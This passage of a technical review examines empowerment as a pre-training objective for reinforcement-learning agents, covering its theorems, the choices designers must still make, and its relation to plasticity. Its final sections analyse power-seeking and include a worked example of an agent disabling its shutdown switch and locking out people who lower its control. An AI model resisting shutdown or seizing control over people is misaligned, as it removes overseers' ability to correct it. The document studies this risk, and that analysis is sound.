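and the starting point that achieves the minimum is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information. An agent can produce that average by picking one of the skills at random in each episode, with the right probabilities.

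If the rewards are large enough, the penalty for missing any of them exceeds the penalty for moving, so the agent goes all the way to the best vertex. Its total penalty is then the divergence from its starting point to that vertex. The opponent therefore picks a task whose best vertex is as far away as possible, and the agent should start from the point that minimises the distance to its furthest vertex. Pushing the skills apart moves their average to the middle, and an older result in information theory shows that the average of the skills with the highest mutual information is this central point.

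In the hallway world, an agent that starts by tossing a fair coin between left and right pays at most 0.9 bits. If it starts by going left three quarters of the time, the opponent puts the reward in the right room, and the agent pays 1.8 bits. If it always goes left, the cost has no upper limit. (The published proof allows the adapted agent any distribution over states, even an unachievable one, but the argument above works without that liberty.)

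The theorem's weak point is its adaptation step, which is equivalent to one step of natural gradient descent, a standard optimisation method, applied directly to the agent's occupancy (where it spends its time). A real agent can only change its policy's parameters, and it must explore to find out how each change affects its occupancy. Eysenbach and colleagues describe the procedure as idealised and note that it leaves out how the agent gathers data and updates its parameters. Yang and colleagues object that most practical methods fine-tune one of the skills, whereas the theorem concerns an agent that starts from the average of all of them.

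### Empowerment as a radius

This theorem takes the agent's starting state as given. An empowerment-seeking agent can choose where to be when the task arrives, so it needs to know which states are good ones to start from. Ji and colleagues answer this by giving each state $s_0$ its own polytope $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$, made up of the occupancies that the agent can achieve from there. They proved that

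$$\mathcal{E}(s_0) = \min_{q} \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The right-hand side is the radius of the polytope, which is the divergence from its centre $q$ to the furthest achievable occupancy. Potential empowerment is therefore large when the agent's possible futures are far apart. In the hallway, the radius is 0.9 bits. Inside either room, the agent has only one possible future, so the polytope is a single point and its radius is zero.

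Researchers had noticed since at least 2008 that empowered states tend to be central, and Ji and colleagues present the theorem as an explanation. In the theorem, though, the centre $q$ is a distribution over future states, not a place on the map, so one has to check whether empowered states are also central in the everyday sense.

In an open five-by-five grid, the middle cell is the most empowered. Ji and colleagues then added walls, a key at the top of a hallway, and areas that the agent could enter only with the key. From the bottom of the hallway, the empowerment-seeking agent walked up to the key, took it and returned to the middle of the grid, where it could reach more places with the key than without it.

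Another experiment divided an eight-by-eight grid with a wall that had a single gap, either in the middle or at the edge. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent had the most empowerment at the gap in both versions. With a discount factor of 0.5, which gives little weight to anything beyond the next few steps, this happened only when the gap was in the middle. When the gap was at the edge, the agent had more empowerment in the centre of either side of the wall.

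To map empowerment in these worlds, the researchers found vertices by optimising for rewards. For each starting state in the open grid, they drew 500 random rewards and computed the best achievable occupancy for each reward. They then ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on the vertices they had collected. This sampling can miss some vertices, so the results are lower bounds on the true empowerment.

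Doorways score highly because an agent standing in one gains a lot by committing to a direction. Ji and colleagues proved a version of this for all discrete worlds, and the hallway illustrates it. Suppose the agent makes repeated attempts from the hallway, and each attempt has a 10% chance of ending at every step. If the agent picks left or right at random each time, it needs 2.2 attempts on average before one ends in the left room. If it always goes left, it needs 1.1. Halving the number of attempts counts as a gain of 1 bit. Committing makes no difference to the 10% of attempts that end in the hallway, so the average gain is 0.9 bits, which is the hallway's empowerment.

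### A guaranteed return

To model adaptation, Ji and colleagues consider an agent that has a set of skills from its current state. Once a reward is revealed, the agent runs whichever skill earns the most, without any further learning.

The result assumes that rewards are random. Each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so any single skill earns nothing on average, and any expected gain comes from being able to choose among skills. If all states count equally, the variance of each reward equals the number of states. This keeps the result from depending on how finely the world is divided into states. If every state is split in two, the agent spends half as much time in each, and doubling the variance exactly compensates.

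Under these assumptions, the average return from the best skill satisfies

$$J(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_z \mathbb{E}_{p(s_+ \mid s_0, z)}[r(s_+)]\Big] \;\geq\; \frac{I(Z; S_+ \mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.80$$

with the mutual information in nats. If the skills achieve the state's full potential empowerment, every bit of it guarantees a return of about 0.34.

The simplest case has two states and two skills, and each skill always reaches a different state. The empowerment is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats, so the guarantee is 0.34. The true value is 0.80, the average of the larger of two random rewards that each have a variance of 2.

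The proof has two steps, and the first accounts for most of the gap. The first step compares one skill with the average of all the skills, instead of comparing the skills with each other, which lowers the figure from 0.80 to 0.40. The second step converts the distance between the skill and the average into mutual information, which lowers the figure to 0.34.

With more skills, the guarantee falls further behind. These are the figures when each skill reliably reaches its own state:

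| Number of skills and states | Empowerment | Guaranteed return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 nats | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.10 nats | 0.54 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 2.30 nats | 1.14 | 4.87 |
| 100 | 4.61 nats | 2.28 | 25.1 |

The last column grows partly because the variance of the rewards rises with the number of states. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests and concluded that the bound is most informative when an agent has strong control over a few distinct outcomes.

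### Why the bound doesn't rank states

A higher guarantee does not always mean a higher return, because noise reduces empowerment much faster than it reduces reward. In the earlier example, the agent's two actions have the wrong effect 10% of the time. These errors cut its empowerment from 1 bit to 0.53, but they cut the return from its best skill by only a fifth, from 0.80 to 0.64. The agent still collects most of the reward because its actions usually work, even though an observer is much less sure what it was trying to do.

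A state with several unreliable skills can therefore be better preparation than one with fewer reliable skills. In Ji and colleagues' example, one starting state has two skills that always reach their targets. The other has three skills, each of which reaches its own target 77% of the time and otherwise ends up at one of the other two. The second state has the higher return, even though the first has more empowerment.

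The example's result depends on the rewards having different variances, 2 in one case and 3 in the other. If both starting states belonged to the same world, the variances would be equal, and the state with two options would give a very slightly higher return. If the three skills are instead 80% reliable, the state with three options gives the higher return even when the variances are equal.

| | Two options, always reliable | Three options, 77% reliable | Three options, 80% reliable |
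|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.57 bits | 0.66 bits |
| Return, with variance equal to the number of targets | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Return, with a variance of 1 throughout | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

An agent choosing between these states by empowerment would always go to the one with two options. The loss is small here, and the theorem still holds, since every return in the second row is above its guarantee. But an empowerment-seeking policy relies entirely on the ranking, which the theorem doesn't cover.

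### Control that makes no difference to the reward

In continuous worlds the problem is much worse. Ji and colleagues imagine an agent with $K$ skills, each of which takes the agent straight to a different target, all within a tiny distance $\epsilon$ of one location. The empowerment is $\gamma \log K$, however close together the targets are. With 1,000 targets inside a circle one centimetre in radius and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 9 bits. But if the reward changes by at most one point per metre, the rewards from any two skills differ by at most 0.018 points per step. Adding targets increases empowerment without limit, while shrinking $\epsilon$ can make the advantage of choosing between them as small as one likes.

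The guarantee for discrete worlds avoids this only because it assumes that each state's reward is independent. Two neighbouring states can then have very different rewards, so an agent benefits from telling them apart. Real tasks rarely have such rewards. If a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, placing it a millimetre to the left is almost as good.

The simulated ant's tiny movements, described earlier, show the same problem in practice. The noise that Ji and colleagues added to the decoder's input in *Scaling Empowered Agents* limits the estimated empowerment, but even differences larger than the noise may not matter to the task.

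Measuring distance is a more direct solution. For rewards that change by at most one point per metre, the largest possible difference in average reward between two skills equals the Wasserstein distance between their occupancies. In the example with 1,000 targets, that distance is at most 1.8 centimetres, so an objective based on it would give the agent almost no credit. This is a point in favour of Yang and colleagues' approach and the distance-based reasoning behind METRA. But measuring distance only helps if the distance reflects what tasks will reward, and Yang and colleagues note that choosing a suitable distance may require a lot of prior knowledge.

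### When tasks favour some features over others

The guarantee also assumes that all states are equally relevant to the tasks. Suppose an agent can stand next to a dial with 16 settings or next to a light switch. Both work perfectly and instantly, so the dial offers 4 bits of empowerment and the switch offers 1. If every task is about the light, the agent should wait by the switch, but an empowerment-seeking agent goes to the dial, where none of its 16 skills affects the reward.

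Ji and colleagues proved that this can happen at any level of empowerment. If rewards vary more in some directions than in others, one has to multiply the guarantee by $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance in the direction where rewards vary least. If that variance is a hundredth of its usual value, the guarantee falls to a tenth. If it is zero, there is no guarantee, and for any number of skills one can construct tasks where the agent gains nothing by choosing between those skills.

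This version of the bound is very conservative. A single state that no task rewards reduces it to zero, even though the effect on the agent may be small. A designer therefore can't use the bound to estimate how much an uneven set of tasks would hurt in practice.

The shape of the bell curve probably matters less than the assumption that all states are alike. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) studied a related method that learns features of the world in advance to prepare for unknown tasks. He compared tasks with random rewards everywhere, tasks with one random goal, and tasks with a few rewards scattered at random. The best features were the same for all three. This suggests that the same preparation can suit very different tasks, as long as none of them favours particular states, though the result is not about empowerment.

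Other proofs rely on the same assumption. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapts an earlier theorem to show that an agent's effective empowerment sets a lower limit on its average reward across goals. The proof assumes that rewards are uniform over states, and that the agent's probability of choosing a sequence of actions increases exponentially with the reward it expects from that sequence.

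Whether empowerment prepares an agent well therefore depends on which tasks the agent will face. Ji and colleagues call their result a partial answer to the AI hypothesis of Salge and colleagues, and conclude that the hypothesis does not hold in general for empowerment under its current definition.

### Why the theorems don't cover fine-tuning

Neither theorem describes what happens when an agent fine-tunes a neural network on a new task.

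| | Eysenbach and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | the worst possible reward | random rewards that treat all states alike |
| What the agent starts with | the average occupancy of its skills | a set of skills from one state |
| How it adapts | one exact move to a new occupancy | picks the best skill and learns nothing more |
| What the theorem measures | missed reward plus the cost of moving | average reward from the best skill |

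Neither includes the number of training steps. In a small world, a standard algorithm will eventually find the best policy from almost any starting point, so pre-training should be judged by how much sooner the algorithm finds it. The return from the best existing skill doesn't measure this, because an agent might have a mediocre skill that it can quickly improve, or a good one that is hard to improve further.

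Geometry based on occupancies also leaves out the network. Two networks with different weights can behave identically, and so be the same point in the polytope, yet learn a new task at different speeds. A network may also be unable to represent some policies. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this could leave holes in the polytope or split it in two, and their proof requires that neither happens.

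To pick its best skill, an agent also needs to know how much reward each one would bring. Trying them all is easy if there are 25, but harder if each trial is a long episode with random results. The guarantee also applies only once the agent is in the empowered state. If the task starts somewhere else, the agent first has to reach that state, and it may pass the goal on the way.

Neither theorem covers the agents in Schneider and colleagues' gridworld experiment. Ji and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply because the empowerment-seeking policy takes the agents to an empowered state but gives them no skills to choose from there. Eysenbach and colleagues' theorem would favour the capacity-achieving policy, which was a worse starting point for REINFORCE than the empowerment-seeking policy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which considers the worst-case goal and assumes adaptation in one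 exact step, because the experiment averaged over all the goals and REINFORCE adapts by trial and error.

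## What must the designer still specify?

Empowerment pre-training uses no task reward, but the designer still has to define what counts as control. That means choosing the agent's sensors and actions, how much two outcomes must differ to count as distinct, how far ahead to look, how many skills to train, how much noise to add and which environment to train in. Each of these choices can change which states the agent prefers.

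### Sensors, actions and the training world

Salge and colleagues gave three simulated agents the same objective but different bodies. One could climb a single block, one couldn't climb, and one could fly. Each agent started in a world of blocks three cells wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five levels. It could pick up, place and destroy blocks, and it took whichever action led to the highest estimated 15-step empowerment.

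After 1,000 actions, the climber had usually dug down and used the blocks to build staircases. The flyer had cleared away much of the earth, which was only an obstacle to it. The agent that couldn't climb had usually stayed where it was, because it couldn't have got back out of a hole.

The researchers' other choices shaped these results too. They counted only the agent's location as an outcome, so a block was useful only as a step. If they had also counted the blocks' positions, moving them would have been a form of control in itself, as with the pushable box described earlier. The world also had a ceiling, so the flyer couldn't gain space by going up and cleared the ground instead. In a taller world, it would have had less reason to dig.

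The designer has to limit what the agent can sense or do. If an agent had every possible sensor, including one that recorded every action it had ever taken, it could tell all action sequences apart, and every state would get the same maximum score. A horizon that is too long also evens out the scores. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-knowing, all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one state to another.

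Empowerment can help to choose an agent's sensors. Klyubin and colleagues evolved sensor layouts for an agent moving around the source of a marker substance. The best layout showed where the source was if the agent started nearby, but only its direction if the agent started far away. However, the researchers also had to apply a small penalty for each sensor, so instead of choosing the sensors they had to choose the size of the penalty.

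### Resolution and noise

The designer can directly set how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different, instead of adding noise. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines empowerment relative to such a resolution, $\varepsilon$.

Even the choice of units can change what the agent does. Suppose two readings count as different if they are at least 0.1 apart. A ball that the agent can push along a ten-metre track then has about 100 distinguishable positions, or 6.6 bits. A joint that turns through one radian has about 10, or 3.3 bits, so the agent should go to the ball. If the designer records the same joint in degrees, it has about 570, or 9.2 bits, and the agent does better by moving its joint.

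### A remote control with 100 channels

The proof by Bastankhah and colleagues that an agent can ignore a randomly changing screen doesn't apply if the agent has a remote control. With a button for each of 100 distinguishable channels, the remote offers $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits in a single step. A junction with five exits offers $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. An empowerment-seeking agent therefore prefers to sit and change channels, unless the designer intervenes:

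| Designer's choice | Remote | Junction | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every channel counts as a different outcome | 6.64 bits | 2.32 bits | remote |
| The sensor sorts the pictures into only four kinds | 2 bits | 2.32 bits | junction |
| The only buttons are for the next and previous channels | 1.58 bits | 2.32 bits | junction |
| The agent learns only five skills | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | neither |
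| The screen is not among the sensors | 0 bits | 2.32 bits | junction |

A longer horizon makes the distraction worse. On an open floor, an agent can reach 113 cells in seven steps, or 6.82 bits, which is slightly more than the buttons alone give. But an agent next to the remote can press a button and then walk six steps. If it can still see the screen, that gives at least 8,500 combinations of channel and position, or 13 bits. The remote also attracts the agent from further away, because the agent only has to be within seven steps of it.

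Csaky (2026) proves in *Prediction and Empowerment* that such a distraction can be arbitrarily large. For any numbers $m$ and $n$ above 1, there is a world where an agent maximising empowerment chooses $m$ bits of irrelevant control and leaves $n$ bits of its target unknown. He proposes counting a controllable feature only if changing it would help the agent learn about the target or would affect the task reward. This would rule out the remote, but during pre-training there is no target or task to check features against.

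Automatic methods can find out what an agent affects, but the designer must still specify which of those things matter. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) describes a method that takes random actions and identifies the parts of the input that respond. To test it, the researchers added between 6 and 100 irrelevant inputs to simulated robots' observations, including some that imitated the robots' own sensor readings. On three tasks, robots that used the filtered input did about as well as robots that received only the true state. However, the filter would keep a television whose picture responds to the agent pressing buttons, whether or not the picture matters.

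Treating all the channels as one outcome is therefore a value judgement. The channels are worth learning if a household robot's owner will ask it to find the news, but they are a distraction if it will only carry laundry. Some skill-learning methods let the designer express such judgements directly. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains each skill to affect particular variables while limiting side effects on the rest, so one skill might make coffee and another toast.

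### Are these choices easier than writing rewards?

A defender of empowerment can reply that the designer makes these choices once, whereas every task needs its own reward. Some evidence supports this. Salge and colleagues used the same settings for all three bodies. Garg and colleagues used the same noise level for all nine sets of recordings, but they chose the weight of their exploration bonus separately for each combination of task and recordings.

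The reply is convincing for a robot that will do hundreds of tasks with the same body in similar surroundings. It is weaker for a robot that will do only three, especially since somebody still has to write the rewards for fine-tuning. Mistakes in the shared choices also do wider damage than a faulty reward, which spoils only one task, where the designer can look for the fault. A poor choice of sensors, for example, affects every later task and may show up only as slow learning.

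The designer's choices can also come close to specifying the task. When Ji and colleagues measured their simulated ant's empowerment over the ball's position alone, they decided that the ant's job was to move the ball, though they left open where it should go. This is still less work than writing a reward for each destination, as long as all the later tasks involve the ball.

### Pre-training outside a simulator

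Most unsupervised skill discovery still takes place in simulation, according to *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025). Intrinsic rewards encourage an agent to explore and vary its behaviour, but don't measure whether a movement is safe for real hardware. The paper's four-legged robot learned its skills entirely in simulation before using them in the physical world, and its designers chose which state dimensions each skill-learning method should cover.

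Practice on real hardware is also slow. Ji and colleagues' SEE method took 500 million steps to train each ant. At 20 actions per second, a physical robot would need more than nine months of continuous operation to take that many steps.

A robot can also make mistakes that it cannot undo. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) varied how reversible mistakes were in five physics simulators. As mistakes became harder to undo, agents that had to continue from wherever they ended up became permanently stuck, while agents that returned to a starting position after each episode kept learning. This failure did not occur in the same layouts when mistakes were reversible, so it was not caused by the difficulty of the task. A safety system could recognise danger from camera images, but it prevented accidents only where the robot could still avoid the trap.

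Empowerment, which the benchmark did not test, does give an agent a reason to avoid traps. The agent that couldn't climb stayed out of holes, but it had an exact model of its world. An agent that is still learning may have to fall into a hole to find out that it can't get out. Even with an exact model, the non-climbing agent overestimated its options, because it counted all the places it could dig down to, although it could never have come back from them. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only states from which the agent can return.

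Designers can instead specify what the robot must avoid. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) presents URSA, a system that learns skills on real robots. The user supplies a cost function based on a hand-defined set of safe states, and every skill must satisfy it. This brings back a small amount of reward specification. Learning from recordings, as Garg and colleagues do, avoids new accidents during pre-training, but someone must first collect suitable recordings.

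Real robots also see only part of their surroundings. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions and senses its coordinates. If it knows where it started, its four moves lead to four predictable readings, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it started, it can't tell from the reading which move it made, and its empowerment is zero. A robot with a poor camera might therefore avoid a room it could control well.

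Other agents make control less stable. Salge and colleagues summarise work by Philippe Capdepuy on several agents that each maximise their own empowerment. In some worlds, one agent can gain only at another's expense, while in others they all end up with a lot of control. In one simulation, the agents could sense only the density of other agents in each direction. They had nothing to sense when too far apart and couldn't move when too close together, so they formed structures that balanced sensing against room to move. A robot that learns to control an empty corridor may have much less control once people start using the corridor, and its empowerment estimates will then be out of date.

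### Plasticity and retraining

An agent that is good at controlling its surroundings might be less responsive to them, which would matter if it later had to learn something new. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, study this trade-off. They define plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its later actions. For one environment and a run of $n$ steps, it is

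$$\mathfrak{P} = \sum_{t=2}^{n} I(O_{1:t-1}; A_t \mid A_{1:t-1})$$

Here $O_{1:t-1}$ is everything the agent has observed before step $t$, and $A_t$ is its action at that step. Each term measures how much the observations help to predict $A_t$ once the earlier actions are known. An agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity. The full definition covers any two stretches of time and takes the highest value over a chosen set of environments.

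The agent's observations are the environment's output, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, the influence of Alice's actions on Bob's is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

The trade-off follows from a conservation law. The influence of actions on observations and the influence of observations on actions add up to the total information that the two sequences share:

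$$\underbrace{\mathfrak{E}}_{\text{empowerment}} + \underbrace{\mathfrak{P}}_{\text{plasticity}} = I(A_{1:n}; O_{1:n}) \leq n \min\big(\log_2 |\mathcal{A}|, \log_2 |\mathcal{O}|\big)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{O}|$ are the numbers of possible actions and observations. (The published bound counts one step too few, but the conservation law supports this version.) With two possible actions and two possible observations, 100 steps allow at most 100 bits in total. If the agent has 90 bits of empowerment, it can have at most 10 bits of plasticity. Below the limit, both can rise together. Csaky derives a similar budget for agents whose actions and observations share an interface with limited capacity.

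The theorem doesn't prove that an agent pre-trained on empowerment will be hard to retrain. Its $\mathfrak{E}$ is effective empowerment, which is zero for an agent that stays in its most empowered state, so the theorem doesn't restrict that agent's plasticity any further. The trade-off also applies only when empowerment and plasticity are measured over the same stretches of time. Abel and colleagues point out that an agent could alternate between periods of high empowerment and periods of high plasticity.

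Plasticity in this sense is also different from the ability to learn. A thermostat has plasticity because the temperature determines when it switches on, but it never learns. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) therefore recommends reporting a measure of learning alongside plasticity, such as how much the agent's parameters change. Conversely, an agent can learn its way through an unchanging, deterministic maze and still have zero plasticity, because its earlier actions already determine what it observes.

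Abel and colleagues illustrate a more practical concern with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and a hidden random process controls the light. At the other end, the lever always works. If the mouse stays where the lever works and keeps using it, it can't find out whether the hidden process has changed. Similarly, an agent that stays where it has the most control may never encounter the reward for a new task, even if it could easily learn from that reward.

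Rewarding plasticity instead causes the opposite problem. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) trained agents to maximise it. In a world with two states and two actions, the final policy had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no effective empowerment. In a larger world, the agent had to choose between a room where its moves worked normally and one where every action took it to a random cell. It chose the random room, where there was always something new to react to. This resembles the noisy TV problem. A useful agent would need some balance between plasticity and empowerment.

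Retraining may also be difficult for a reason unrelated to control. Neural networks often get worse at learning new things as they train, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Long pre-training could cause this whatever the reward is, and no published experiment appears to have measured whether empowerment reduces or increases the loss. One could test this by pre-training two identical networks for the same number of steps, one on empowerment and the other on novelty, and comparing how quickly they learn a new task from the same starting state.

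## Would an agent trained to seek control also seek power over people?

An agent that maximises only its own empowerment has a reason to seek power over people whenever those people affect how much it can control, because the formula treats a person like any other part of the environment. The agents described so far are too limited for this to matter. The worry is that more capable agents trained in the same way might seek such power, and that fine-tuning might not remove what they learned in pre-training.

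### Power as a means and power as a goal

In most arguments that AI systems will seek power, power is a means to some other goal. Whatever an agent is trying to do, it will usually do better with more money, more computers and no risk of a shutdown. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones. Such an agent seeks power only as far as it helps with the final goal, while an agent trained on empowerment seeks control whether or not it has any use for it.

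Suppose a robot has 2 bits of empowerment at each step while it is running, and somebody will switch it off for good in 100 steps. If its task is a single delivery that takes 50 steps, it has no reason to interfere with the switch. If its reward is empowerment, with a discount factor of 0.99, it loses 73 of the 200 discounted bits it would collect without the shutdown. Disabling the switch would increase its total reward even if that left it with no control for the next ten steps, because it would lose only 19 bits in that time.

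People can also lower an agent's empowerment by being unpredictable. In an earlier example, an agent whose two actions went wrong 10% of the time lost nearly half of its 1 bit of empowerment. If the errors come from a person who sometimes gets in the way, the agent can recover the loss by locking that person out. By contrast, someone who reliably does any of four things on request can raise the agent's empowerment by up to 2 bits, provided the agent can see the results. This gives the agent a reason to keep obedient people around that doesn't depend on what those people want.

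An agent can sometimes gain control without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with any suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way, which is the relevant case for an agent that resists shutdown.

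### POWER and empowerment

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the argument about means a mathematical form. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how much reward an agent could collect from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

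Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total discounted reward that any policy could collect from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot change its current state, and the fraction converts the total into an average per step.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down has a POWER of 1/2, since it gets whatever the shutdown state happens to be worth. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either gets the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. The same reasoning gives $n/(n+1)$ for $n$ states:

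| States the agent can choose to stay in | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shut down) | 0 bits | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.800 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.9990 |
| 2,048 | 11 bits | 0.9995 |

POWER levels off because an agent that already has 1,024 options rarely gains much from having more. Empowerment rises by one bit each time the number of options doubles, so an agent that maximises it would risk more for extra control. Suppose an agent with 1,024 options can attempt something that will either double them or lead to a permanent shutdown. If it maximises POWER, it should try only if the chance of failure is below about 0.1%. If it maximises empowerment, it should accept a chance of failure of up to 9%.

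Empowerment and POWER usually rise together. In worlds with discrete states, Ji and colleagues' theorem guarantees an agent a certain average return from its best skill, and that return is nearly the same quantity as POWER. High empowerment therefore guarantees some POWER, although the two measures can rank states differently.

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER is the better measure and give examples in which empowerment misjudges how much choice a state leaves open. In one, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. The same happens in a hallway with four rooms if the agent has to return to the hallway after each visit. After one step the agent can be in any of the four rooms, so its empowerment is 2 bits, but after two steps it must be back in the hallway, so its empowerment is zero. Empowerment keeps alternating between these values however long the horizon gets, while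 POWER settles at 0.65 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Versions of empowerment that average over many horizons, such as Schneider and colleagues', also avoid this problem.

Averaging doesn't help with another example. Suppose an agent picks one of two rooms and then leaves by one of two exits, where it stays. In one building each room leads only to the exit on its own side, and in the other both rooms lead to both exits. Empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon in both buildings, because there are always two places the agent could be. But if there is one reward in the left room and another at the right exit, the agent can collect both only in the second building. With random rewards and $\gamma = 0.5$, POWER is 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could be repaired by measuring influence over the whole path instead of the state at one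 moment, which would give 1 bit for the first building and 2 for the second.

POWER measures what an agent could do with the best possible policy, which can overstate the power it really has. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery numbers, but we wouldn't normally say that a person with a ticket has the power to win. Potential empowerment has the same flaw. Turner and colleagues suggest counting only what the agent could do with the policies it knows. Empowerment estimates based on learned skills already do something similar, so an agent's measured empowerment grows as it becomes more capable, even if its surroundings stay the same.

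### Does ordinary training lead to power-seeking anyway?

If agents seek power whatever their reward, pre-training on empowerment might add little to the danger. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, keeping options open is the best policy for most reward functions. Here "most" means most of the ways to shuffle a reward function's values among the states. If an agent can stay forever in any of 100 states, one of which is shutdown, then shutdown has the highest reward in only 1% of the shuffles.

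These results don mean that agents always seek power. In one example, an agent can go north, from where it can eventually reach any of three final states, or north-east, from where it can reach only two. Going north gives it more POWER (0.75 against 0.67), but going north-east is better for two thirds of random reward functions, because north is a detour. An agent with a task would therefore usually go north-east, while one trained on empowerment, with a long enough horizon, would always go north.

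The theorems in that paper cover only exactly optimal policies, which trained agents rarely have. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to many other ways of making decisions. The extended argument relies on someone being able to redirect the agent towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as its reward.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, go further and argue that a sufficiently general agent seeks power for its own sake. Their starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. A variant called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every plan. Hayashi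 and Takahashi add a penalty for the difference between its predicted behaviour $\zeta$ and the best policy $\pi^*$, and show that the penalty appears in a formula for variational empowerment:

$$\text{variational empowerment} = I(\text{actions}; \text{future}) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i)\right]$$

As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$, the penalty shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises. The paper concludes that a drive to keep options open can lead directly to power-seeking, even in an agent with a harmless aim such as scientific curiosity.

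The mathematics supports a weaker claim than this. Suppose an agent has two buttons and the best policy is always to press the left one. At first the agent expects to press each half the time, which gives a penalty of 1 bit. Once it has learned to press the left button, the penalty is zero, so its variational empowerment has risen by 1 bit. But it still has the same two buttons. It has become better at predicting its own behaviour, and nothing has drawn it towards a state with more buttons. Hayashi and Takahashi also show that their agent eventually performs as well as AIXI, so the extra term need not change what it does in the long run. Their argument assumes unlimited computing power and includes no experiments, so it is weak evidence about trained systems. For an agent pre-trained on empowerment, the argument isn't needed, because the designer has chosen control as the reward.

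### What philosophers make of the argument

The philosopher Tarsney concludes that the idea that agents seek power by default is partly true but may predict less than people expect. He describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to every possible outcome. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, any agent that cares about outcomes at all will choose that situation and accept at least a small risk to reach it.

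Real choices are seldom so clear, because gaining one ability often means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. With ten possible outcomes, his example gives an agent two options. Option A lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. The agent should choose A if its goal is to avoid a single outcome and B if its goal is to bring one about.

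Empowerment ranks every pair of situations, and A scores slightly higher, with 0.15 bits against 0.13. An agent trained on empowerment would therefore choose A even though it has nothing to dread. In this respect, its behaviour is easier to predict than that of an agent with unknown goals.

Tarsney thinks the argument is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents with many rivals. Being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever an agent's goals are, but seeking power among many rivals is risky and means giving up other things the agent values.

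Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an agent's other values would not restrain it.

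He also objects to counting rearrangements of a reward function. If someone helps an old lady across the street, he argues, it is irrelevant that most rearrangements of that person's values would favour robbing her, because nobody assigns values by shuffling, and neither does a designer who trains an agent sensibly. In another objection, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The theorems then imply that most agents would go to Dreamland. If they would, the danger has an easy fix. If a clever agent would instead see that all those states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

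These objections are weaker against empowerment pre-training. Here the designer has trained the agent to seek control, so we don't have to guess its goals by counting possible ones. Thorstad has other values that keep him from robbing banks, but an agent trained only on empowerment has none, and fine-tuning may give it only a task. Tarsney suggests that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to dislike power as to like it, but pre-training on empowerment makes the agent more likely to like it.

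Dreamland, however, might work on such an agent. The agent could move freely between Dreamland's 1,000 states, which would give it almost 10 bits of empowerment. If it had less than that outside, it would have a reason to go in. The television with 100 channels was a nuisance for the same reason.

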